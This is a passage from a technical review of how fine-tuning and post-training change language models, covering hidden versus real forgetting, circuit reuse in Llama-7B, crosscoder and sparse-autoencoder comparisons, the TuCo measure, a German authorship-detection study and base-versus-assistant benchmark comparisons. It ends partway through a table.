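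Palit and colleagues show how tuning can hide many facts at once. They pretrained a small model on facts about invented people, such as their home towns. The answers for half the people (group A) came from one list, and the answers for the other half (group B) came from another. They then tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's list. Recall of group A's facts collapsed quickly, partly recovered while the model was still training only on the new people, and then declined slowly.

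The collapse happens because all the questions have a similar form. Let α measure how much the model's representations of different questions have in common. To a good approximation, training on the new facts moves the hidden state h_a of every old fact in the same direction:

dh_a/dt = −α · δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. At first this signal mostly pushes towards the new list of answers. Suppose an old fact gives the correct answer, Boston, a score of 8, another city from the old list 5, and a city from the new list 4. If the shared movement adds 6 to every city on the new list, the model will choose the new city with a score of 10. Yet Boston still beats the other old city, so the information that this person comes from Boston has survived. The recovery begins once the model has learned the new facts individually, because the shared movement then gets in the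 way of those facts too and training reverses it.

When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part from the model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. This decline comes from changes specific to each fact, which build up and do not reverse. The facts that a model seems to lose in this kind of tuning can therefore be mostly hidden early on, with more of them actually lost later.

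They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion parameters, using facts it knew before tuning. They tuned it either on invented people with random attributes or on real products and their manufacturers. Recall of the old facts fell in both cases but recovered only in the model tuned on invented people. The researchers then removed the largest component, a single direction, from the total change to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, even in the model tuned on products, while removing a random component of equal size had no effect.

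That control makes this a more convincing test of deletion than pruning alone, and the model had learned from real text. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so it worked partly by undoing the tuning. But when Palit and colleagues compared models partway through tuning, at equal recall of the new facts, the edited model still recalled more of the old ones. These results come from one model tuned on lists of facts. Assistant training covers a much wider range of answers, so its errors may not push the model as strongly in one direction.

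*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) gives a similar account of apparent losses when developers tune a model on one task after another. It separates performance into knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a given task, and finds that the first steps of tuning on a new task often undo the alignment. It recommends freezing some layers to prevent this.

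### Entity tracking in Llama

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied machinery in Llama-7B, a base model of ordinary size, and in three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B had been fine-tuned on conversations between users and a chatbot, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B on arithmetic problems. Goat's training used LoRA, while FLoat's changed all the weights. The models were given descriptions of what seven boxes contained ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q...") and asked what was in one of them.

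The researchers looked for the relevant machinery in the base model by running the model on a problem while replacing the signal along one internal path with the signal from a scrambled problem. If the probability of the correct answer dropped sharply, the path mattered. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Some heads find the position of the right object in the list and pass it on, and others use that position to fetch the object. The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in every model, replacing every other head's output with its average.

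| Model | Whole model, % correct | The 72 heads alone, % correct | Share of performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (base) | 66 | 66 | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67 | 65 | 97% |
| Goat-7B | 82 | 73 | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | 82 | 72 | 88% |

Guessing would score 14%, and random sets of heads scored almost zero. The base model's circuit was still present in all three tuned models and had the same function. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in the arithmetic models from scratch, they found larger circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original. Fine-tuning had apparently added heads with the same function.

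The researchers also replaced the outputs of the heads that fetch the object in Llama-7B with those of the corresponding heads in Goat or FLoat. Llama's accuracy rose to about the level of the tuned models. The base model could evidently use these outputs, so the tuned models must still encode the information in a similar way.

This is an unusually clear case of a positive Δ on an unfamiliar task. The arithmetic problems contained no boxes, yet the tuned models scored 16 points higher than their base by using its existing machinery better. This supports the selection view on mechanism and the improvement view on results. But Prakash and colleagues studied only one task, and tuning did no harm on it, so we would expect the circuit to survive. A task on which the assistant does worse than its base would be a harder test of whether machinery survives.

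### When tuning does destroy machinery

In the compiled models, the learning rate largely determined whether the old machinery survived. At a rate of 0.01, the tuned model learned to detect b's but still detected a's, and Jain and colleagues could restore the a-counter by retraining at a very low rate. At 0.1, tuning on strings without the correlation distorted the old mechanism, and retraining did not restore it. The models also counted b's best on unfamiliar strings at this rate. A model can therefore lose old machinery and still generalise well on a new task that does not need it.

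In a second compiled task, the model sorts letters and then reads off the one at a certain rank. The researchers tuned it to read off a different rank, which requires the same sorting step. At the lowest learning rate, 0.0001, tuning changed only the reading step, and accuracy was 91%. Rates of 0.001 and 0.01 damaged the sorting step, and accuracy fell to 29% and 53%. At 0.1 the model reached 99%, presumably because it could learn a replacement for that step. The tuning strings in these runs had no built-in correlation, so a shortcut like "add 2" cannot explain the failures.

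The length of tuning also matters, as Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in, say, six ways, then tuned it on text that used only three of them. The model soon stopped producing the deleted expansions, but it could still interpret them when they appeared earlier in a text and use them to predict what came next. It lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more tuning, at about the time its internal representations of deleted and permitted expansions began to diverge.

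Their explanation starts from the optimiser, Adam, which makes each weight update about as large as the learning rate η, however large or small the gradient is. If successive updates all point the same way, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they point in random directions, it moves only about η√t. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to

1/η for steady movement, and 1/η² for random drift.

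Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate and found that suppression of the old rules followed the first formula and loss of representations followed the second. Reducing the rate tenfold would make suppression take ten times as long and loss a hundred times as long. By the time the behaviour had changed, random drift would be about a third (1/√10) of what it was at the original rate. Rofin and colleagues recommend low learning rates because of sharpness, and this is another reason to prefer them.

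To check that drift caused the loss, Luo and colleagues changed the training objective so that it stopped pushing down rules the model had already suppressed. The representations still decayed on the same schedule. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values slowed or prevented the decay, while strong weight decay made it happen sooner.

They found the same order of events in a small model pretrained on English and French and tuned only on English. It stopped writing French long before 100 steps, but could still use a French passage to predict the English text that followed. After about 100 steps, it began to lose this ability, and its representations of real French sentences became more like those of shuffled words. If the researchers reintroduced French before that point, the model recovered it immediately, but after that point it relearned French much less effectively.

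Reading French is outside the fine-tuning distribution of a model tuned only on English, so here the loss of machinery at least coincides with an out-of-distribution failure. The figure of 100 steps is little cause for concern about real assistants, because it depends on the model and the learning rate, and assistant data normally include more than one language. In two larger programming models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation only "in limited cases".

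*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measures damage to circuits in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct during further tuning on science questions. SFT disrupted the circuits more than RL did and made the model forget more. This suggests, but does not prove, that the circuit damage caused the forgetting. Because the model was already an assistant before this tuning, the comparison does not show what was lost between the base model and the assistant.

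### Very long SFT and the loss of plasticity

A model can also lose plasticity, the capacity to improve with further training. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tuned EvoLM-4B, a four-billion-parameter base model, on maths solutions for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, then ran RL on maths problems. The 32-pass model predicted each next token with extremely high confidence, and RL improved it less than it improved the 2-pass model.

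The researchers tried to repair the fine-tuned model before RL in two steps. First, they averaged its weights equally with the base model's, as in WiSE-FT. Then they found the neurons that contributed most to the overconfident predictions and reset them to their base values. The table gives average accuracy (%) on three sets of science and general knowledge questions outside the tuning data.

| SFT model | Before RL | After RL |
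|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 7.4 | 14.1 |
| 32 passes | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| 32 passes, averaged and reset | 2.8 | 15.3 |

The repair probably did not recover lost machinery. Before RL, the model with 32 passes did slightly better on unfamiliar questions than the one with 2, so the longer tuning had caused no visible OOD damage. The repair then lowered the 32-pass model's score from 8.3% to 2.8%, but it restored the model's ability to benefit from RL. Averaging alone accounted for most of the gain, with a score of 14.8% after RL. The same treatment also raised the 2-pass model's score after RL from 14.1% to 16.3%, but lowered its maths score by about a point. It therefore seems useful for more than repairing extreme overtraining.

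The scores are also hard to interpret. Two of the three tests normally offer four options per question, so guessing would give about 25%, and most of these scores are well below that. The models probably often failed to give an answer that the grader could accept. If so, a gain of three points may reflect better formatting. On Qwen3-8B, a stronger model that the researchers trained to use software tools, the OOD scores after RL were nearly the same, at 60.3% with moderate SFT, 59.9% with excessive SFT and 60.5% after the repair.

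None of these studies shows that lost machinery caused an out-of-distribution change in a full-size assistant. Testing this would require a task on which the base model still beats its assistant when each has a suitable prompt. Researchers could then copy activations from the base model into the assistant, the reverse of what Prakash and colleagues did, and see which component restores the score. They would also have to show that the assistant relearns the task no faster than a model that never had the ability.

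## What changes inside full-size assistant models

An assistant has the same architecture as its base model, so researchers can compare the two networks part by part. At each token, every layer of both networks produces a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes as input. Researchers mostly use five methods to compare the networks.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. People can often name what a feature responds to, such as legal text or a request for a summary. A crosscoder does the same for two models at once, using a single dictionary in which each feature has one version for the base model and one for the assistant. This should make features that only one model uses easy to spot.

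A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's activations to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

The other two methods combine the two models. Model stitching puts the lower layers of one model under the upper layers of the other, and the hybrid's behaviour indicates which layers a difference comes from. Activation patching copies activations from one model into the other at chosen layers and tokens to see whether the answer changes. Prakash and colleagues used a form of activation patching when they copied the outputs of attention heads from fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B into Llama-7B itself.

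### Most features survive

In 2024, researchers trained separate autoencoders on a middle layer of Mistral-7B and of its chat version. They rebuilt the chat model's activations with the base model's autoencoder and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. The chat model predicted text almost as well as it did with its own autoencoder, although the base model's autoencoder used more features. The reverse swap also worked, as did the same test on a small Qwen model.

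The swap failed on Gemma v1 2B, where the weights of the base and chat versions differ unusually much. In the other models it failed only on activations with extremely large values, which made up fewer than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at special tokens such as the start-of-text token. Training Mistral's base autoencoder on another 5 million tokens fixed this, whereas training a new one had taken 800 million.

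Most of these tests used ordinary web text without a chat template, where an assistant should most resemble its base model. On a set of about 50 chat instructions, both autoencoders did worse, but the one from the base model still did about as well as the other.

### Features found only in the assistant

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used crosscoders to look for features that post-training had added to Gemma 2 2B. If d_base and d_chat are the two versions of a feature, and ‖d‖ is the length of a version, then the score

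Δ_norm = ½ · [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

is 0.5 for a feature that matters equally to both models and 1 for one with no base version. By convention, features that score above 0.9 count as "chat-only". A crosscoder of the original type found 3,176 of them, but most turned out to be present in the base model as well.

One cause of the overcount is the penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse. Besides the errors in rebuilding the activations, the original crosscoder minimises

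μ · Σ f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖),

where f is how active each feature is and μ sets the strength of the penalty. At f = 1, a version with true strength s ends up with length s − μ, or zero if that is negative. Suppose a feature has strength 3 in the assistant and 1 in the base model, and μ is 1. The crosscoder records 2 and 0, and the feature looks chat-only. Its true strengths would give a score of 0.83, which is below the cut-off.

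*Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders* (Minder and Dumas, 2025), an earlier version of the work, explains the other cause in more detail. Suppose both models represent sarcasm in the same way, but on some texts that representation is active in only one of them. The dictionary should then have a shared feature for the texts where it is active in both, and a separate feature for each model's exceptions. But the penalty is the same if the crosscoder drops the shared feature and uses only two features, one per model, so a shared concept may look new.

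The researchers fixed most of this with a different training rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features in each batch of text. Because the number of kept features is limited, using two where one would do wastes a place. They then tested how much each supposedly chat-only feature helped to rebuild the base model's activations. Most of those from the new crosscoder helped little, so they were specific to the assistant. The new crosscoder found fewer chat-only features than the original, and they make up less than 5% of its dictionary of at least 70,000 entries.

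Many of these features are easy to interpret. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, another to insulting generalisations about a group of people, and another to false statements by the user. Others respond to jokes, missing information or the length of answer the user wants. One feature for personal questions activated at 57 on "When were you scared?" and only 16 on "When are people scared?".

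About 40% of the chat-only features activate mainly on chat-template tokens. Minder and colleagues ran the base model's activations through the assistant's upper layers, but used the assistant's own activations at template tokens. This brought the predictions at least as close to the assistant's as adding the most chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features did. A plain document contains no template tokens, which could help explain why assistants sometimes continue one as a base model would.

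### Are new features harder to find?

The finding that post-training mostly reuses old features may partly result from the tools used. An autoencoder trained on the base model has no entry for features that post-training adds, so they end up in the part of the activations that it fails to reconstruct. If a new feature is rarely active, the average reconstruction score hardly drops. A crosscoder can represent new features, but an entry for a feature that rarely appears in its training text would barely reduce its training error. It is therefore most likely to miss features that matter only on unfamiliar inputs.

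Minder and colleagues found direct evidence that the crosscoder misses a lot. Replacing the base model's activations with the crosscoder's full reconstruction of the assistant's activations closed 78% of the gap between the two models' predictions over roughly the first nine tokens of an answer, but only 59% over whole answers. The part of the assistant's activations that the crosscoder could not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap over whole answers, so it contains at least as much information about the assistant's behaviour as the reconstruction does.

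The crosscoder can also err in the other direction, because it cannot distinguish a feature that post-training created from an old one that now responds to different inputs. The original version clearly exaggerated the number of new features. Even so, the small share of chat-only features is only weak evidence that little is new, and claims that assistants reuse persona features from pretraining need the same caution. The comparison also covers only one middle layer of a small model.

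### How many weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of published checkpoints from before and after RL, counting preference methods such as DPO as RL. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged even after more than 8,000 steps of RL applied directly to a base model. SFT left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged in the models they examined.

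Nearly every weight matrix changed to a similar extent, and the changes had almost the highest rank possible, so they were not confined to a few directions as LoRA's changes are. Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time and freezing the rest. The resulting models were almost identical to those from the original runs and scored about two points higher on average.

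The researchers attribute the sparse changes mainly to training on text the model was already likely to write. Penalties for moving away from the starting model made little difference.

"Unchanged" here means equal to within 0.00001 in bfloat16, a fairly coarse number format. Near 0.02, bfloat16 can only represent values about 0.00012 apart. With the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.000001, each training step moves a weight by about 0.000001. A weight near 0.02 would need about 60 steps in the same direction before it changed in the saved model, and even then it would change only if the training software kept a more precise copy. RL runs often use lower learning rates than SFT, so rounding may account for part of the contrast. The figures show that most weights barely moved, but not that RL did not change them at all.

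A count of changed weights doesn't indicate what the changes do, because thousands of weights can change without affecting an answer, while changing a few others can reverse it. Changing fewer weights therefore doesn't guarantee that RL preserves more of the base model's behaviour, though Mukherjee and colleagues suggest it as a possible explanation for findings that RL does.

### Fine-tuning's share in a single answer

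Averages over a whole model can hide large differences between inputs. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, therefore measure how much fine-tuning contributes to the assistant's response to one particular prompt. They run the assistant, and at each layer l they give the same incoming activations x_l to the corresponding layer of the base model. The assistant's output at that layer then splits exactly into two parts:

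P_l = base layer's output on x_l
F_l = assistant layer's output on x_l − P_l.

They add up each part over all layers at the last token of the prompt and calculate

TuCo = ‖Σ F_l‖ / (‖Σ P_l‖ + ‖Σ F_l‖).

For example, if the summed base part has length 9 and the summed fine-tuning part has length 3, TuCo is 0.25. Nuti and colleagues prove that if the fine-tuning part stays small relative to the base part throughout the network, the two models have similar activations in the last layer.

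Tuning Contribution (TuCo), a measure of how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's output, was much lower on web text than on chat messages. It was also lower on prompts in languages with little training data, such as Swahili, and on inputs designed to defeat safety training. This fits the idea that an assistant works more like its base model when the input is unlike its tuning data.

Making the fine-tuning part larger or smaller while the model is running also changes the model's behaviour. It improved scores on some subjects in MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, by up to 5%. In Llama 2 13B, making the fine-tuning part 25% larger increased the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%.

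Fine-tuning can have a large effect on an answer even when TuCo is low. The formula adds up the layers' contributions before measuring the length of the total, so a contribution that a later layer cancels is absent from the total, even if the layers in between used it. A very small contribution can also decide between two answers that are almost tied.

### A judgement that post-training made worse

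*Represented but misread* is the study that most directly connects internal changes to performance on an unfamiliar task. It compares six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their assistant versions. The models read German texts and had to judge whether a human or an AI had written them. A keyword search of OLMo 2's roughly 940,000 SFT conversations found no request of this kind, so the task was probably outside its post-training data. However, the search covered few conversations in German.

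The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. For each text, the study calculated the model's preference for answering "AI":

v = log P("AI") − log P("human").

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher v than a randomly chosen human text. The measure of sensitivity is

d′ = √2 · z(AUC),

where z converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. If the model puts 76% of such pairs in the right order, d′ is 1. At 50% it is 0, and at 24% it is −1. A general leaning towards one answer doesn't affect d′, because raising v by the same amount for every text leaves their order unchanged. A negative d′ means that the model found human texts more AI-like than the AI ones.

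The table gives the median d′ of linear probes, and the average d′ of the six models' own answers to the same plain prompt.

| Texts | Probes | Base models' answers | Assistants' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | 0.11 | −0.29 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

The probes separated the texts well, so the models contained the information needed to tell them apart. That information was not deep, since a classifier that used only word frequencies did as well or better. The models' answers reflected little of this information, and post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), which is about the difference between ordering 60% of pairs correctly and guessing. d′ fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. Across three wordings of the prompt, the average decline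 was 0.29, but only eight of the 18 combinations declined under all three.

A user would rarely have noticed the difference, because with the plain prompt most of the models gave the same one-word answer to over 95% of the texts, whatever their underlying preferences. Adding sixteen labelled examples to the prompt improved most models' results, but in all five comparisons the assistant still did worse than its base model. A better prompt may not be enough, then, to restore the base model's sensitivity.

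### Information about how common AI texts are

In another test, the prompt also stated what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising the share from 20% to 80% should increase the log-odds of "AI" by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

for every text, if a model treats the figure as a prior probability and combines it correctly with the evidence. The base models reacted too little, with average shifts between 0.18 and 1.40. Five of the six assistants reacted too much, with shifts between 3.67 and 10.93. The odds should go up sixteenfold, but a shift of 10.93 multiplies them by more than 50,000. The exception was the reasoning version of OLMo 3, which shifted by 1.21, about as much as its base model.

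The assistants' preferences also varied more from one text to another, which accounts for part of this increase. Relative to this variation, the stated share still gained influence in five of the six models, but by much less than in the raw figures. The shift also depended on the prompt's wording, falling from 10.65 to 5.61 in the assistant version of Gemma 3 4B when the prompt named the human share first. A user who mentions in passing that most of the texts are probably machine-written could therefore strongly influence an assistant's preferences, at least in models of this size.

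### A judgement that post-training repaired

*Represented but misread* applies the same method to 748 pairs of true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Post-training mostly helped here. In every base model, the probes reached the highest d′ the test could measure, 4.54.

| Model | Base model's answers | Assistant's answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
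| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The figures for the Gemma base models are less reliable, because they put only about a fifth to a third of their probability on the two permitted answers. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time. Their preferences may have followed whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". In the study, a probe trained on statements without negation made this mistake on negated ones.

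OLMo 2's SFT data contain 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, so this task was closer to its post-training data than judging authorship was. Post-training may improve the use of existing information on tasks like those in the tuning data and sometimes disrupt it on others. Two judgement tasks are too few to establish this pattern, and post-training slightly lowered OLMo 3's score on the negated statements.

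### Where the changes occur

The developers of OLMo 2 and Apertus also released their SFT checkpoints, and most of each change had already happened by that stage. The study could therefore stitch and patch between the base and SFT checkpoints.

For authorship, stitching suggested that the decline came from the early layers. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the SFT model had −0.04. A hybrid with the first eight layers from the base model and the other 24 from the SFT model scored 0.59, while the reverse hybrid scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first six SFT layers were enough to produce the full decline. For the negated statements, the repair depended on layers 9 to 16 in both models.

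The hybrid results warrant some caution because both Apertus hybrids scored outside the range of the two original models. One hybrid, with a single SFT layer under the rest of the base model, scored 0.73. Stitching shows that certain weights can transfer a difference to another network, but not necessarily that the difference arises in those weights in normal use.

A model produces its answer at the last token, and the question's tokens can draw on the text before them. In patching experiments halfway through the network, copying the text's activations between the two checkpoints had no effect on authorship judgements, but copying those for the question and answer cue transferred the whole difference, in both directions. The SFT models seem to have represented the text much as their base models did, but used it differently when they reached the question.

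This description doesn't fit every case. In the lower layers of Apertus, copying the activations for the text into the base model transferred roughly a quarter to a half of the difference. For negated statements in OLMo 2, copying only the statement's activations at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair, even though all the layers above were the base model's. SFT had improved how the model represented the statement, and the base model's upper layers could use the improved representation. In Apertus and the two Gemma models, the statement's activations transferred at most 19% to 45% of the repair, depending on the model. In all four models, the activations after the statement carried the whole repair from about the middle of the network onward.

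### What 2,000 labelled examples changed

To test whether tuning data can determine how a model uses such information, the study fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some runs also included 1,994 judgements of who had written German news texts, with either correct or random labels, while others had no added judgements. The table gives the average d′ over three runs of each kind.

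| Test texts | Correct labels | Random labels | No added judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts like the training news | 4.28 | 0.13 | −0.30 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

The correct labels helped greatly on similar texts and also on textbook summaries, a different kind of writing by a different AI. On the chat messages, the same labels made the model worse than chance. The study applied a probe trained only on news to the chats and found that the properties that distinguish AI news from human news indicate the wrong label there. The probe came from the untuned base model, yet its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models tuned on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for random labels.

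The models had evidently learned to answer from cues that are valid for news, and they kept using those cues on text where they mislead. This is a measured example of the kind of failure Murray and colleagues describe, in which a model applies a habit from one dataset where it doesn't fit. It also shows that training on correct data can improve a model on one unfamiliar kind of text and harm it on another.

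Tuning barely changed how the network represented the texts. Probes worked about as well after tuning as before, and a probe trained on the base model almost always transferred to the tuned model's text activations without loss. The model's answers can still change a lot. Suppose an answer depends on one feature with a weight of 0.1, and tuning changes the weight to −0.1. The feature is the same and the weight has moved by only 0.2, but the model now ranks every pair of texts in the opposite order. A small internal change can therefore cause a large change on unfamiliar inputs, for better or worse, so a high overlap in features or weights does not ensure safety.

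### How much one preprint can establish

Other researchers cannot fully repeat the authorship experiments, because the author could not release the chat messages, the newspaper articles or the human textbook summaries. The newspaper segments come from only 14 articles, and the author chose the main set of 18 comparisons after seeing all the results. The average decline is based on six model families, and its p-value of 0.012 would be easier to trust if the result were repeated with new texts and larger models.

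In the training experiment, training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline that OLMo 2's official SFT had caused. These conversations made up only about 2% of the official data, and the study trained LoRA matrices rather than all the weights. The experiment shows that labels can determine which cues a model uses, but it does not show which part of the official data made OLMo 2 worse at judging authorship.

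The general argument does not depend on the private texts, however. The negated statements are public, and the study provides a script for repeating the main analyses, which show a large improvement in Apertus and a smaller decline in OLMo 3.

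## Base and assistant models compared on the same unfamiliar tasks

The authorship study compared models of up to 12 billion parameters on one kind of judgement. Munjal and colleagues tested eight base models and the assistant version of each, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, on problems with definite answers. They scored the models by pass@20.

Three of the four tests cover maths. GSM8K contains school word problems, Math-500 contains harder problems, and Math-Perturb Hard alters Math-500 problems so that a memorised method no longer works. The fourth test, MedCalc, has about 1,000 clinical calculations, such as working out a drug dose or a risk score from a patient's notes. It is probably the least familiar to an assistant, although the researchers did not search any tuning data for similar questions.

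### Clinical calculations

The table gives the percentage of MedCalc questions that each model solved within 20 attempts, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Base | Assistant | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 42.7 | 30.4 | −12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 56.8 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1 | 60.2 | −9.9 |
| Llama3-70B | 51.7 | 44.9 | −6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.0 | 65.8 | +2.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 76.2 | 70.1 | −6.1 |

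The base model led in four of these six pairs. With about 1,000 questions, DeepSeek's gap is small enough to be due to chance, but a gap of six points or more probably isn't.

The table leaves out Llama3-3B and SmolLM-3B, which showed the largest gaps in the study (33 and 23 points in favour of the base model). Their base models have identical scores in six of MedCalc's seven categories and differ by less than a point in the seventh. Two different models are very unlikely to score this similarly, so one row probably contains the other model's results, and neither gap is reliable. The results with one worked example have a similar problem, because the base scores for Qwen3-0.6B match the base scores for Qwen3-8B with no example in all seven categories.

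The assistants' scores also depended heavily on the prompt. In the table above, the prompt told them to think step by step. Without that instruction, Kimi-K2's assistant fell from 70.1% to 38.0% and DeepSeek's from 65.8% to 40.9%. The base models' scores are identical in both conditions, so the researchers seem to have run them only once. Removing the instruction therefore changed DeepSeek's Δ from −22.1 to +2.8. With one worked example in the prompt, the base model led in all five of the larger pairs, by 2.9 to 19.1 points.

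### Two ways of producing 20 answers

Munjal and colleagues did not generate the two sets of answers in the same way. For a base model, they took the 20 most probable first tokens and let the model continue from each one, always choosing the most probable next token. This guarantees 20 answers with different beginnings. For an assistant, they sampled 20 answers at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature T changes the probability p_i of each possible next token to

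p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T),

so a low temperature strongly favours the most probable token. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At T = 1 it picks the second one 40% of the time. At T = 0.05 the odds against it are 1.5 to the power of 20, so it picks that token about once in 3,300 attempts. Near ties can still go either way, but many of an assistant's 20 answers were presumably almost the same, which would make its pass@20 little better than its pass@1.

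Variety matters most when there are few possible answers. If a clinical score can take ten values, 20 independent random guesses will include the right one 88% of the time, while a single random guess repeated 20 times will be right 10% of the time. The MedCalc results fit this explanation. Questions about risk and diagnosis often ask for a points score, which is a small whole number, and the base model led in both categories in all six pairs. Laboratory calculations have many more possible answers, and the assistant led on them in three of the six pairs. On diagnosis, Kimi-K2's base model scored 96.7% and its assistant 68.3%, but on laboratory calculations the base model scored 61.5% and the assistant 72.2%.

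The researchers also extracted answers differently for the two kinds of model. They used a small language model to pick out each base model's final answer from its text, whereas the assistants had to give their reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured data format. The GSM8K results suggest that the JSON requirement lowered the assistants' scores.

| Model | Base, no examples | Assistant, no examples | Base, eight examples | Assistant, eight examples |
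|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without examples, an assistant with 0.6 billion parameters beat one with a trillion by 17 points on school arithmetic. This gap is unlikely to reflect ability. Eight worked examples brought the large assistants to between 91% and 98%. Munjal and colleagues infer that assistants rely on examples to reason well, but the examples may only have shown them what kind of answer the grader would accept.

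Grading also affected the results on Math-500, where the base version of Qwen3-14B lost nearly all of its lead over the assistant version under a different grader. The graders compare mathematical notation, and one marked a correct answer of 1/4 wrong because the model had typeset the fraction with a different command. Kimi-K2's base model was 0.4 points behind under one grader and 0.4 ahead under the other. Post-training did help small models under both graders. Llama3-3B's score rose from 29.0% to 67.2% under one and from 33.6% to 64.2% under the other.

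The study reports scores on the altered problems only for assistants, so Δ can't be calculated for those problems. The size of the drop in the assistants' scores also depends on the grader. Qwen3-14B's assistant scored 38 points lower on Math-Perturb Hard than on Math-500 under one grader, and 16 points lower under the other.

Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try the same sampling method on both kinds of model. They wanted to know whether an assistant still wins when its base model gets a better sampling strategy, and the answer is often no. That supports the selection view, because the large base models evidently had most of the ability these tests require. It is poor evidence of damage, since the assistants might have caught up with equally varied attempts. (They might also have stayed behind, as RL-trained models did at large k in the experiments of Yue and colleagues.)

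### Counting losses and gains separately

Two models can have the same average score and still get different questions right. To see what post-training changes on individual questions, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 pairs of models from before and after a training stage, on about 100 sub-benchmarks. Forgetting, F, is the share of questions that a model answers correctly before the stage and wrongly after it. Backward transfer, BT, is the share that it answers wrongly before and correctly after. The change in accuracy is therefore

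Δ = BT − F.

Some changes are only luck, particularly in multiple-choice tests. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among m options. If its accuracy before training is a_pre, the share of questions it got right by guessing is (1 − a_pre)/(m − 1). With accuracy a_post after training, they estimate the forgetting due to chance as

F_chance = (1 − a_pre)/(m − 1) · (1 − a_post),

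and report F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative. The formula for chance gains gives the same number, so the correction normally takes equal amounts from losses and gains.

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%. Lucky guesses before training account for 0.2/3, or 6.7%, of the questions. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 0.3 gives 2%, and subtracting that from raw forgetting gives a corrected figure of 8%. The paper gives about 6% for this example, which does not match its formula.

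The correction is probably too small, because it assumes that questions the model had to guess before training are no harder for it afterwards than any others. If the model still had to guess on all of them after training, it would now miss three quarters of the ones it had first guessed correctly. Those errors would make up 5% of the test, and real forgetting would also be 5%. As a check, Harmon and colleagues used a measure that counts only changes that appear in two runs of each model, and found similar trends.

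They sampled both models at a temperature of 0.6 and ran every test at least three times, so the decoding was better matched than in the MedCalc comparison. They gave base models worked examples in plain text, but usually gave assistants only the question, in the assistant's chat template. The table gives corrected percentages for the ordinary assistant and for QwQ, which went through reasoning training. Both started from the Qwen2.5 32B base model.

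| Type of question | Assistant: forgotten | Assistant: gained | QwQ: forgotten | QwQ: gained |
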